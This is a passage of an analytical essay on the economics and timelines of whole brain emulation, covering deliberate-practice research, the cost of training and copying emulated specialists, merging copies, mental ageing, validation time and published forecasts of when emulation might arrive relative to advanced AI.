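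Ericsson and colleagues argued that deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance, is what counts during those years. Ordinary work teaches less. For example, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, but several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher.

They tested the idea in the study of Berlin violin students mentioned earlier, which compared three groups of ten. Teachers picked students who might become international soloists (the "best" group) and others who were merely good. The third group came from a department that mainly trained music teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By age 18, the best group had practised the most and the future teachers the least.

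The students gave these estimates from memory in interviews, and their diaries showed about five hours less practice a week than they claimed. Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019). This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to.

| Average hours of solo practice by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
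|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practised more than the best, although the difference could be due to chance. Both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished violinists. Group differences accounted for 26% of the variation in practice, compared with 48% in Berlin.

*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 157 results from more than 11,000 people. The amount of practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions, according to *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, 2016). A later correction changed some of these figures by a percentage point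 or two.

The figure for professions describes differences between people who have mostly trained already, so it does not mean that a lawyer could skip law school. If everyone in a firm had the same ten years of training, training would explain none of the differences between them, though none of them could do the job without it. The studies undermine the claim that practice explains nearly all of an expert's advantage, but they do little to weaken the claim that expertise takes about ten years.

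People differ widely in how much practice they need. Among the best violinists in Cleveland, total practice by age 18 ranged from just under 4,000 hours to more than 14,000. In 2007 Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli reported that chess players had taken from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours to reach master level. Unlike a school, which has to teach whoever enrols, the owner of an emulation needs only one fast learner to copy.

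The time needed to reach the frontier of a field seems to be growing. The economist Benjamin Jones reported in 2009 that the age at which American inventors received their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. In a separate study, he estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began to produce major ideas at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century, but at about 31 by its end. They did not make up for the late start by staying productive longer.

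Jones thinks each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he calls the burden of knowledge. Slower academic careers could explain part of the delay. But if he is mostly right, research emulations will need more and more subjective years of study, and copying trained emulations will have to save more to keep training costs low.

### The cost of a copied specialist

Hanson's billion lawyers would share the cost of one education, and *The Age of Em* applies the same plan to jobs in general. Hanson had compared the economics to those of software in his 1994 essay, because nearly all the cost of software goes into the first copy.

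Let C be the cost of training one emulation, N the number of copies that work, L the number of subjective years each of them works, and r the cost of running one copy for a subjective year. Then:

cost per subjective working year = C ÷ (N × L) + r

Suppose training takes ten subjective years, costs nothing beyond running the emulation, and leads to thirty years of work. If r is the cost of running an emulation for one subjective year, the training cost C is 10r. With one worker, training adds 10r ÷ 30 to the cost of each year of work, or 33% of the running cost. With 1,000 copies, it adds 10r ÷ 30,000, or 0.033%.

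Teachers would raise C. If a personal tutor cost twenty times as much as running the emulation, ten years of training would cost 210r. That would add 700% to the running cost of a single worker, but only 0.7% if it were spread across 1,000 copies, so owners could afford teaching that no school can. Ericsson and colleagues cite a 1984 review by Benjamin Bloom in which the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98% of pupils in ordinary classes. Later evidence shows a much smaller effect. In 2020 Andre Nickow and colleagues combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average effect that would move an average pupil ahead of about 64% of the class.

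Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as templates for the next generation. They would delete the rest to free computing power.

The formula shows why this might be worthwhile. Training 1,000 copies for ten years and keeping only the best raises C to 10,000r. If that copy is then used to make 1,000 working copies, training adds 33%, the same as when one worker trains for one career. With a million working copies, it adds 0.033%. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would score a little over three standard deviations above the average. However, the trainees would all start as the same mind, so their results would probably vary less than those of 1,000 different people. Part of the best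 copy's lead would also be luck.

Shulman does not recommend this. He warns that competition could favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, and recognises that an emulation that cared about itself would try to escape deletion.

Copying also makes narrower training worthwhile. Suppose an extra year of study costs r, a year's output is worth about r, and the study raises a worker's output by 1%. Over thirty years, one worker would gain 0.3r, which doesn't repay the course, but four copies of the trained worker would together gain 1.2r, which does. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects emulation labour to settle at some efficient scale, at which copies of one intensely trained emulation do all the work in a certain range of tasks.

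Copying does not shorten the first specialist's training, which still takes ten subjective years plus any hours that must pass at the outside world's pace. For existing professions, scanning an adult who is already trained avoids this wait. If no emulation has experience in a profession, Hanson expects lenders to pay for copies that intend to learn it.

Those lenders would want to be repaid, but if anyone could copy the trained emulation freely, competition would push the price of its labour down to r, and nobody would recover C. Hanson suggests that copies of the same mind might agree to limit their numbers to charge more. He also worries about piracy, since thieves who stole one copy of an emulation could make millions of enslaved copies.

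### What each copy still has to learn

The example of 1,000 copies working for thirty years assumes that somebody wants 30,000 years of the same work and that the training stays useful throughout. Often neither would be true. If a speciality has only so many jobs, then N can't usefully exceed that number, and if the training dates, L shrinks. With C still at 10r and the copies running at human speed:

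| Specialists needed | Years before training dates | Added to running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.033% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 30 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 200% |

Copying therefore saves the most training in large, stable occupations and the least in small, fast-changing ones. Much advanced research belongs in the last rows of the table, especially if Jones is right that researchers are becoming more specialised.

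Skills become outdated at very different rates. David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that American graduates in applied technical subjects, such as engineering and computer science, start with a large pay advantage but lose more than half of it in their first ten years of work. They attribute this to changes in the skills that employers want. Medical knowledge may last longer. In 2002 Thierry Poynard and colleagues had experts reassess 474 conclusions about liver disease published since 1945. The experts still considered 60% of them true.

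A copy that runs fast may finish its career before its knowledge becomes outdated. At 1,000 times human speed, a career of thirty subjective years takes eleven days, and very little law changes in that time. This advantage would shrink if other fast emulations were rewriting the law or making new discoveries.

Jobs also require local knowledge. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano reported in 2006 that when heart surgeons worked at several hospitals, their patients' death rates at one hospital fell as they did more operations there, but not as they did more elsewhere. The surgeons seem to have benefited from knowing a particular team and its routines. A copied surgeon starting at a new hospital would have the original's skill but would not yet know the team there.

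In 2008, Boris Groysberg and colleagues found something similar among star financial analysts. Analysts who changed firms immediately did worse, and the effect lasted at least five years. But those who took their teammates with them showed no significant decline. This supports Hanson's suggestion that owners might copy whole teams that work well together. A copied team would bring its habits and working relationships, though it would still have to learn about the new firm and its customers.

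Let A be the cost of learning one posting and P the number of years a copy stays in it. The full cost is then:

cost per subjective working year = C ÷ (N × L) + A ÷ P + r

The middle term doesn't contain N. If a copy spends half a year learning its particular job and then works for five years, the learning adds 10% to its running cost, however many other copies there are. With 1,000 copies, that is 300 times as much as the ten years of specialist training adds. Copying therefore shifts most of the cost of education from learning the profession to learning the particular job.

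Copies also have to be kept up to date. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of an emulated lawyer, each of which needs a month of study a year to keep up with new law. If every copy studies separately, the firm loses a twelfth of their working time. If one copy studies and the firm replaces the other 999 with new copies of it, the study takes a thousandth as much working time, but the firm loses everything those 999 copies knew about their own clients.

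Hanson thinks a large family of copies could be at a disadvantage in creative work because its members would think alike. He thinks standardised workers might do especially well in contract law, since a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the next. But copies would be poor at checking one another's work. If two unrelated lawyers each independently miss a fifth of the errors in a contract, only 4% of the errors get past both. Two recent copies of the same lawyer would tend to miss the same errors, so a second reading might catch very little.

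### Moving what one copy learns into another

A firm could avoid choosing between updates and local knowledge if it could transfer what one copy had learned to the others. Engineers can easily change a number in an emulation's memory, but it is hard to know which numbers to change.

Suppose a tax lawyer's emulation learns a new statute and its engineers list every synapse that changed. One entry might show that the connection from neuron 4,117 to neuron 90,322 grew by 8%. Another person's brain has no counterpart to neuron 4,117, because its cells grew in different numbers and places and connected during a different life. Its knowledge of tax therefore depends on different synapses, and applying the listed changes to cells in similar positions would probably damage what that person already knew.

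Brains do have something in common at a coarser scale. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people's brains as they watched a film, and worked out how to translate one person's patterns of activity into another's. They could then tell which part of the film a person was watching by comparing the translated pattern with other people's. But each point in such a scan averages over a very large number of neurons, so recognising an experience that people have shared is still far short of writing a new one into somebody's synapses.

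The most striking claim of memory transfer between animals comes from David Glanzman's laboratory, which in 2018 injected RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks into slugs that had not. The injected slugs then withdrew for longer when touched, as shocked slugs do. Even if this result holds up, it shows only that the RNA made the slugs generally more sensitive, not that it carried knowledge of any particular fact, so it offers no obvious way to transfer knowledge of a statute.

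Recent copies of one mind are a more promising case, because at the moment of copying every synapse in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Write w₀ for the synapse strengths they share at that moment, Δa for the changes that copy A then makes, and Δb for those that copy B makes. The simplest merger would be:

merged brain = w₀ + Δa + Δb

This could work if the two copies had mostly changed different synapses. If each copy changed 1% of its synapses at random, only 1% of A's changes would be to synapses that B had also changed. That overlap would rise to 50% if each copy changed half of its synapses.

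However, some brain cells are more likely than others to store a new memory. In 2007 Jin-Hee Han and colleagues raised the level of a protein called CREB in some cells of the mouse amygdala and found that those cells were more likely to help store a new memory. Other work suggests that this is because the cells are more excitable. Two fresh copies of an emulation would start with the same excitable cells, so they might well store their first new memories in the same places. If each copy met a different client in the morning, merging the copies could blend their memories of the two clients.

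The copies would also drift apart as they worked. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues recorded hippocampal cells in mice that returned repeatedly to the same place. Only about 15 to 25% of the cells that responded to the place on one day also responded to it on another given day. Brains also grow and prune synapses, so after some months B might lack many of the connections that A had used.

Artificial neural networks are the nearest working example of combining what separate copies have learned. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues split a network into two copies and trained each on the same pictures in a different order. The average of the two trained copies performed badly if the researchers had split the original before any training, but about as well as either copy if they had split it after some training. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues later took two copies of a trained network, taught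 each a different task, and added both sets of changes to the original. The result kept most of both skills. So adding up changes can work when the copies share enough training. But these networks have fixed wiring and no sleep, neuromodulators or growing synapses, and both groups could measure exactly how well each network did its task.

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson objects that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. In 1994 he had expected merging to come only when people understood the high-level organisation of the brain, and he thought the era of simple emulations would be over by then. The evidence fits his view for copies that have worked apart for years. Merging copies that are a few hours or days old seems possible, but nobody has tried it in a brain.

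Copies of a trained emulation could teach each other. They would share a vocabulary, a set of examples and a way of taking notes, so one copy could probably explain a new statute to another faster than to a stranger. But the second copy would still need subjective time to learn it, and explanation would help less with manual skills such as a surgeon's.

### Whether minds lose flexibility with age

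Owners could reduce the cost of training and local learning per working year by keeping each emulation at work longer. Hanson suspects this has a limit, because after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years an emulation might go mad or gradually become less able to learn. This is a guess, since nobody has lived past 122.

The brain is unlikely to run out of storage space first. By the earlier estimates, its synapses can hold nearly half a million times as much information as an adult remembers. But new memories can interfere with old ones long before storage is full, so the comparison doesn't show that a mind could learn for half a million lifetimes.

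People learn more slowly as they age, though not all abilities decline together. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine analysed online tests taken by nearly 50,000 people. Speed on a simple coding task peaked at about 18 or 19, and short-term memory at about 25. Vocabulary kept improving into the sixties. These results came from comparing people of different ages, and the older people had grown up with less schooling. K. Warner Schaie, who followed the same people in Seattle for decades from 1956, found that most abilities did not clearly decline until the sixties.

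Studies of job-related training show a similar slowing. In 1996 Jennifer Kubeck and colleagues combined results from such studies and found that older adults mastered less of the material and took longer over it. That doesn't make them worse at jobs they already know, since experience can compensate. But in a later chapter, Ericsson describes a view on which people stop improving if they only do familiar work proficiently, and improve further only by deliberately trying to change particular parts of their performance. Part of what looks like ageing could therefore be a lack of practice at learning.

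How much of this decline an emulation would share depends on what causes the decline, and some of the causes lie in the body. In 2014 Saul Villeda and colleagues repeatedly injected old mice with blood plasma from young ones, which improved the old mice's performance on tests of learning and memory. High blood pressure damages small vessels in the brain, and in a large American trial published in 2019, people who received more intensive treatment for it developed mild cognitive impairment less often. An emulation has no blood vessels, and its engineers could give it the simulated blood chemistry of a healthy thirty-year-old indefinitely.

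Other causes are changes in the brain cells themselves. In 2010 Dani Dumitriu and colleagues found that old monkeys had fewer thin dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex than young ones, and that monkeys with fewer of these spines tended to learn a task more slowly. A scan would copy such losses, so an emulation of a 70-year-old would start with a 70-year-old's synapses, and better simulated blood might not restore the lost ones. Further losses would happen only if the model included whatever causes them. Engineers who copied the rules for growing and pruning synapses without understanding them might include the cause by accident.

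Any decline that comes from learning itself would remain. In 2014 Michael Ramscar and colleagues trained computer models of learning on different amounts of text, to represent readers of different ages. The models trained on more text showed some of the patterns that psychologists usually attribute to ageing, such as slower recognition of words, although nothing in them had deteriorated. Older people are also especially bad at memorising unrelated pairs of words, perhaps because they have spent longer learning that such words don't go together. An emulation would inherit this kind of slowing in full, because it results from what the emulation knows.

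Ramscar's account explains results on word tests better than it explains the steeper decline many people suffer in their seventies and eighties, when disease and failing blood vessels are common. An emulation could therefore probably stay flexible well beyond a normal working life, but not for ever. Engineers could test this by running one copy to a subjective age of 90, with its cells and blood chemistry held young, and comparing its learning speed with that of a copy saved at 30.

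The evidence is also relevant to choosing whom to scan. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, say the first donor should be in their mental prime or at the stage when learning comes most easily, and propose an age range of 21 to 65. The upper limit comes from the rules for airline pilots. That limit is reasonable if the emulation will mostly use what the donor already knows, but high if it will have to learn a new profession, since an emulation starts with any decline the donor's brain already has.

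### Restarting from a younger copy

To deal with ageing minds, Hanson proposes keeping backups from before some critical subjective age and training those. An owner might save a fully trained lawyer at 40, let a copy work until 70, then retire it and start another from the saved file. The second copy needs no law school, so C doesn't rise, and in principle every copy could spend its whole career in its best years. Jones's great inventors lost productive years at the start of their careers without gaining any at the end, and restarting from a backup would recover those years.

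If an emulation worked for thirty years at human speed and its owner then restarted it from the file saved after training, the new copy would be thirty years out of date. If catching up took two subjective years, that would add about 7% to the cost of each of the copy's thirty working years, unless the owner had one copy catch up and then duplicated it. At 1,000 times human speed, the thirty years would pass in eleven days, so the file would be only eleven days old. The owner would still have to replace it eventually as knowledge accumulated, and under Jones's burden of knowledge, each new template would need longer training than the last. If training ever lasted until after a mind had started to lose flexibility, restarting from the file would no longer restore full flexibility, and owners would have to divide the subject among narrower specialists.

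Shulman describes a much shorter cycle. People work badly when they are tired, bored or distracted. An owner could therefore save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. If a task required background reading, the owner could save a new file after the reading and start copies from that one. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

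The method gives up nearly all learning on the job. A lawyer restarted every hour is much like an emulation with fixed synapses, except that it can learn within the hour. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that relying on one central version and brief copies of it could greatly reduce innovation, because the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a copy adapted to that task. An owner could let some copies work for years and restart others every hour, but only the long-lived ones would get better at their jobs.

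If the owner restarts the saved file and deletes the old lawyer, the emulation also loses thirty years of cases, friendships and mistakes. Hanson thinks some people would regard losing the time since the last copy as little worse than forgetting a party at which they had drunk too much, and that competition would favour emulations who felt that way. That comparison might fit the loss of an hour, but not the loss of thirty years, which is most of an adult life. An owner who didn't want to delete the old lawyer could let it retire at a slower speed, which would cost less.

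## What learning limits imply for the date of useful emulation

Forecasts of brain emulation usually give the year in which a human brain will first run on a computer. Anyone who hopes to employ an emulated lawyer needs a later date:

date of useful emulation = R + V + T

R is the date of the first stable run, in which the model behaves sensibly for a few days without falling silent or having a seizure. V is the time engineers then spend testing how the model learns over months and years and correcting any faults. T is the outside time that training or retraining takes. Some of this work can overlap, so the sum is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

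### Testing what an emulation learns

Errors in a learning rule show up slowly. A rule that strengthens synapses by 0.1% too much each day will have changed them by 0.7% after a week, which is far less than the 8.3% variation between synapses with the same history. After a year, if nothing corrects it, the change is 37%. Engineers therefore have to let the emulation live for a while before they can judge it. If each test covers Y subjective years and they need n rounds of testing and correction, then:

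V = n × Y ÷ k

A test of one subjective year takes a year at k = 1 and less than four days at k = 100. At k = 0.01, roughly the speed of the Fudan model, it takes a century.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, describes what a failed test might look like. It notes that small chemical changes alter how people learn, as when benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories, while people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo therefore predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would stay coherent while its learning, emotions and personality changed, much as they might in someone who had taken a drug for years. Engineers would find this harder to notice than a crash. Since the scan would have destroyed the original person's brain, they couldn't compare the emulation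 with that person and could only check whether it learned about as well as people generally do.

Trying fifty corrections at once on fifty copies should reduce the number of rounds of testing but wouldn't shorten each round. Three rounds of one subjective year each take three years at human speed. An intact copy of a lawyer might need only a few months to get used to its new body and catch up on the law, so testing would take up most of the time between its first run and its first day at work.

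Engineers could shorten the tests by reading all of the emulation's synapses. If they knew how much a healthy person's synapses change in a day, they could average over trillions of them and might detect a 0.1% drift within a day or two. But nobody knows how much change is normal, because researchers have only followed small patches of living synapses.

Engineers could do much of the testing on animals before the first human run. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an invertebrate, such as a snail or an insect, then scanning it and checking whether the emulation still responds as trained. Mice would come next, followed by larger mammals, which would show how well memories and skills survive. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, and by the roadmap's estimates a computer of a given price could emulate a mouse 11 to 19 years before it could emulate a person.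 In those years, engineers could test emulated mice over many lifetimes. If mice and people share most of their learning rules, the human tests might then turn up few new errors. However, a mouse lives only two or three years, so mouse tests can't show whether a memory lasts for twenty.

### Three kinds of scan at three speeds

How long training takes depends mostly on what the scan preserved. The table below relies on these assumptions:

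- An intact adult scan needs three subjective months to adapt to its body and catch up.
- A degraded scan needs five subjective years of relearning. This is a guess, since nobody has ever retrained such a copy.
- An untrained emulation needs twenty subjective years of upbringing and education.
- Each also needs three test rounds of one subjective year.
- The speed stays constant, and no time with living people or physical objects is included.

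| | k = 0.01 | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, three rounds | 300 years | 3 years | 11 days |
| Training an intact adult scan | 25 years | 3 months | 22 hours |
| Retraining a degraded scan | 500 years | 5 years | 18 days |
| Raising an untrained emulation | 2,000 years | 20 years | 2.4 months |

The times at k = 100 are too optimistic for most jobs. If the copied lawyer has to spend 500 hours with human colleagues and clients, those hours alone would take three weeks, even if the meetings ran around the clock. An untrained emulation with human caregivers would still need the ten and a half years of childhood estimated earlier.

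Testing an untrained emulation also largely means raising it. In the earlier example, failed upbringings would take 24 years before the 20 years in the table could begin.

The times at k = 0.01 are misleading for a different reason, which is that nobody would use the same computer for 2,000 years. Suppose the owner keeps moving the emulation to faster machines. The slowest of the trends that Sandberg and Bostrom use has a given sum of money buying ten times as much computing power every 6.4 years. If the emulation's speed rose at the same rate, then after t outside years it would have lived through:

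subjective years = 0.01 × (6.4 ÷ ln 10) × (10^(t ÷ 6.4) − 1)

An emulation that started 100 times slower than real time and sped up as hardware improved would finish its first subjective year after about 10 outside years instead of 100, and its twentieth after about 18 instead of 2,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the links between chips improve more slowly, by a factor of 1.4 every two years. If those links limited the emulation's speed, it would finish its first year after about 17 outside years and its twentieth after about 35.

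Starting early would gain very little. On the faster of these two trends, k would reach 1 after about 13 years. An owner who left the emulation switched off until then would complete the twenty subjective years only four months later than one who started at once. So if the first emulation were very slow, its builders would mostly be waiting for better computers, and useful emulations wouldn't be delayed by thousands of years.

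### What the forecasts count

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap dates emulation mainly by when computers will be powerful enough. Sandberg's later *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) also accounts for scanning and neuroscience. He ran the model 100,000 times, with random values for everything he was unsure of, and recorded when emulation arrived in each run. The survey of neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for dates, and Max Schons gave his own estimate in his essay for Asimov Press. The LessWrong memo gives a date relative to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

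| Forecast | First human emulation | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before mid-century | Computers able to run a detailed electrical model of the brain |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064 | Hardware, scanning and neuroscience all ready |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Median 2125 | Emulation achieved |
| Asimov Press, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | First generic human model |
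| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | About a year or more after AGI | First copy of a particular person |

None of these dates includes time for training an emulation, or for watching a human emulation learn over several years.

Sandberg and Bostrom based their date on a model of the brain's electrical activity that needs 10²² calculations a second. They extrapolated two trends in computing to estimate when a billion dollars would buy a machine that fast, and got about 2022 and 2049. The earlier date was far too optimistic. Frontier, the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer of 2022, cost about $600 million and managed roughly 10¹⁸ calculations a second, ten thousand times too few. But they may also have overestimated what an emulation needs. The memo uses the 2025 report to start from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second for a fairly detailed model, about 700 times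 fewer. These two errors partly cancel out, so the mid-century forecast has held up better than the assumptions behind it.

The roadmap also suggests leaving out the growth of new neurons if an emulation has to work faithfully for only a few days. This is a sensible simplification for a first run, but an emulation that has to hold a job for years might need to grow new neurons.

In each of his scenarios, Sandberg took the latest of three dates:

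R = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

For hardware, Sandberg drew a level of detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future path for computing power. He assumed that serious work on scanning would start within the next thirty years and take about a decade. He treated the neuroscience as far less predictable. Emulation arrived before 2040 in only 2.4% of scenarios, and half of the arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses.

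His model has no V or T, but they are easy to add. Three years of testing would move the median from 2064 to 2067, a small change compared with the 27 years between his quartiles. Three years of testing and twenty of upbringing would move it to 2087, which is later than three quarters of his original dates.

The delay from slow learning would also vary between scenarios, and would matter most when computing power is what holds emulation back. Hardware comes last in 56% of scenarios, and the project can then barely afford to run one emulation at human speed, so testing and training take their full length. Neuroscience comes last in 35%, and by then computers have usually been getting cheaper for years. The first emulation might then run fast and learn quickly, as far as communication between chips allowed.

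The neuroscientists' median dates were 2045 for the nematode worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons is much more hopeful about small animals, expecting a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. Part of the gap may come from different ideas of success, since the survey was about memory and Schons's essay is about building models. The survey's respondents know more about memory than most forecasters do, but they aren't necessarily experts on the cost of microscopes or computers.

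Schons calls his estimate for human emulation optimistic, and it depends on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. The newest forecast is the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026. It draws on the same 2025 report and also puts human emulation a few decades away.

Schons also expects the first models to be generic, because modellers will have to combine many brains to get enough data. This affects usefulness more than the exact year does. People store the same knowledge in different synapses, so a blend of many brains would probably not retain anyone's knowledge of, for example, tax law. Such a model belongs in the last row of the scenario table. If it first ran in 2048 at human speed and somebody raised it successfully at the first attempt, it would finish its education in 2068. By then, an emulation made from an intact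 scan of an adult lawyer's brain might already be useful.

### Learning compared with the other delays

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Asimov Press, the Trust expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and to require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

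Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough to map a mouse brain, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. His main reason is that AI tools have started to take over the proofreading. PATHFINDER, a program Google released in 2025, reduces the human work about 80-fold by learning what real neurons look like and rejecting implausible joins. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million, which fits his higher figure. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, is trying to make the job easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

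For now, the largest American programme, at the National Institutes of Health, has the more modest goals of scanning about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and having the infrastructure to map the whole brain by 2033.

A human brain is over a thousand times larger. Schons estimates that its first map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions each. The State of Brain Emulation Report shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling towards about $1 by 2030, or about $86 billion for 86 billion neurons. But Schons expects the entire first human emulation to cost only tens of billions, so his date already depends on mapping becoming considerably cheaper.

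Scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion, by the memo's estimate, and take some 190,000 microscope-years, or ten years with 19,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but that estimate combines the speed of one existing microscope with the resolution of another, and nobody has yet built an instrument with both. Even with unlimited equipment, preparing the tissue would take several weeks.

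Measuring learning rules would add expense and delay. The memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then taking them apart to see what changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. The neurons take one to three months to mature, so each new batch of experiments starts with a wait that more money can't remove. The field would have to pay most of the expense only once if, as the memo argues, people differ mainly in their wiring.

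Running the emulation while it learns would also be expensive. The author estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at a total of $40,000 an hour. At human speed:

one subjective year ≈ 8,760 hours × $40,000 ≈ $350 million

Three years of testing would then cost about $1 billion, and twenty years of upbringing about $7 billion. The earlier estimate of $74 million for twenty subjective years covered only electricity, while this one covers renting the chips. Both estimates are rough, and many of the memo's figures were worked out with the help of an AI model.

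The same chips could run the emulation at up to about five times human speed (k = 5), according to the memo, which would cut the cost of each subjective year to $70 million. The limit is the time each chip needs to update its 4.3 million neurons, about 11 microseconds for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At k = 10, it would have only 10 microseconds. At k = 5, a subjective year takes about ten weeks, and twenty subjective years take four calendar years. The last column of the scenario table would need a different kind of machine.

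If an intact adult scan works, learning adds a few years and perhaps a billion dollars to a project that will probably take decades and tens of billions. Some of those years may not delay useful emulations. At the memo's prices, an hour of an emulation's work would at first cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. With computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years, closing that gap would take another 10 to 15 years, and engineers could do their testing in the meantime. At human speed, raising an untrained emulation would take longer than that, and a series of failed upbringings could take longer than mapping the brain.

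### If advanced AI comes first

The memo predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, whereas emulation without AGI's help is decades away. Steven Byrnes also expects advanced AI to come before emulation. He thinks emulation requires understanding the brain's circuits, and that anyone who understood how those circuits learn could build an AI on the same principles without scanning a brain.

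Their conclusion about which technology comes first doesn't imply that emulation will be late. According to the memo, AI far more capable than people could automate proofreading and design better experiments, leaving mainly the physical work. It estimates 3 to 12 months for measuring the learning rules, 2 to 4 months for checking the methods on a mouse, and another 2 to 4 months for scanning a human. It puts the total at about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically at over a year. If AGI arrived in ten years, emulation could follow in the late 2030s, a decade before Schons's optimistic date.

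Schons doubts that AI would speed things up so much. He points out that the work consists of dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go no faster than the chemistry. The memo's timetable also includes no time for watching a human emulation learn, although its author calls long-term behaviour particularly hard to validate. Three test rounds, each lasting one subjective year, would add seven months at k = 5, more than doubling the best case. AI might reduce the number of rounds by finding faults sooner, but it couldn't make a subjective year pass faster than the hardware allows.

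An emulation that arrived after AGI might also have little work to do. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged in 2008 that human-level AI would remove some of the economic reasons for emulation. The memo's author expects emulations never to compete with AI on ordinary intellectual work, because the brain didn't evolve to run efficiently on chips. If so, a thousand copies of a trained lawyer would be useful only to clients who wanted that particular person.

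The strongest reply is that the order could change, and the memo acknowledges two ways this might happen. Emulation would arrive meaningfully sooner if it received funding on the scale that AI does now, hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments might also agree to stop developing more powerful AI, which would leave time to finish emulations and a reason to want them. The memo puts the chance that emulations are useful and countries agree to such a halt at only 1%, but this is the product of two 10% guesses.

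Slow learning would do the most harm during a halt that might collapse at any moment. The author gives the example of a halt that has a one-in-twelve chance of ending each month and an emulation that takes twelve months to build. The halt has about a 37% chance of lasting until the emulation is built. Adding seven months for testing lowers the chance to about 20%. If the scan preserved no knowledge and somebody had to raise the emulation for twenty subjective years at k = 5, the chance would be below 1%.
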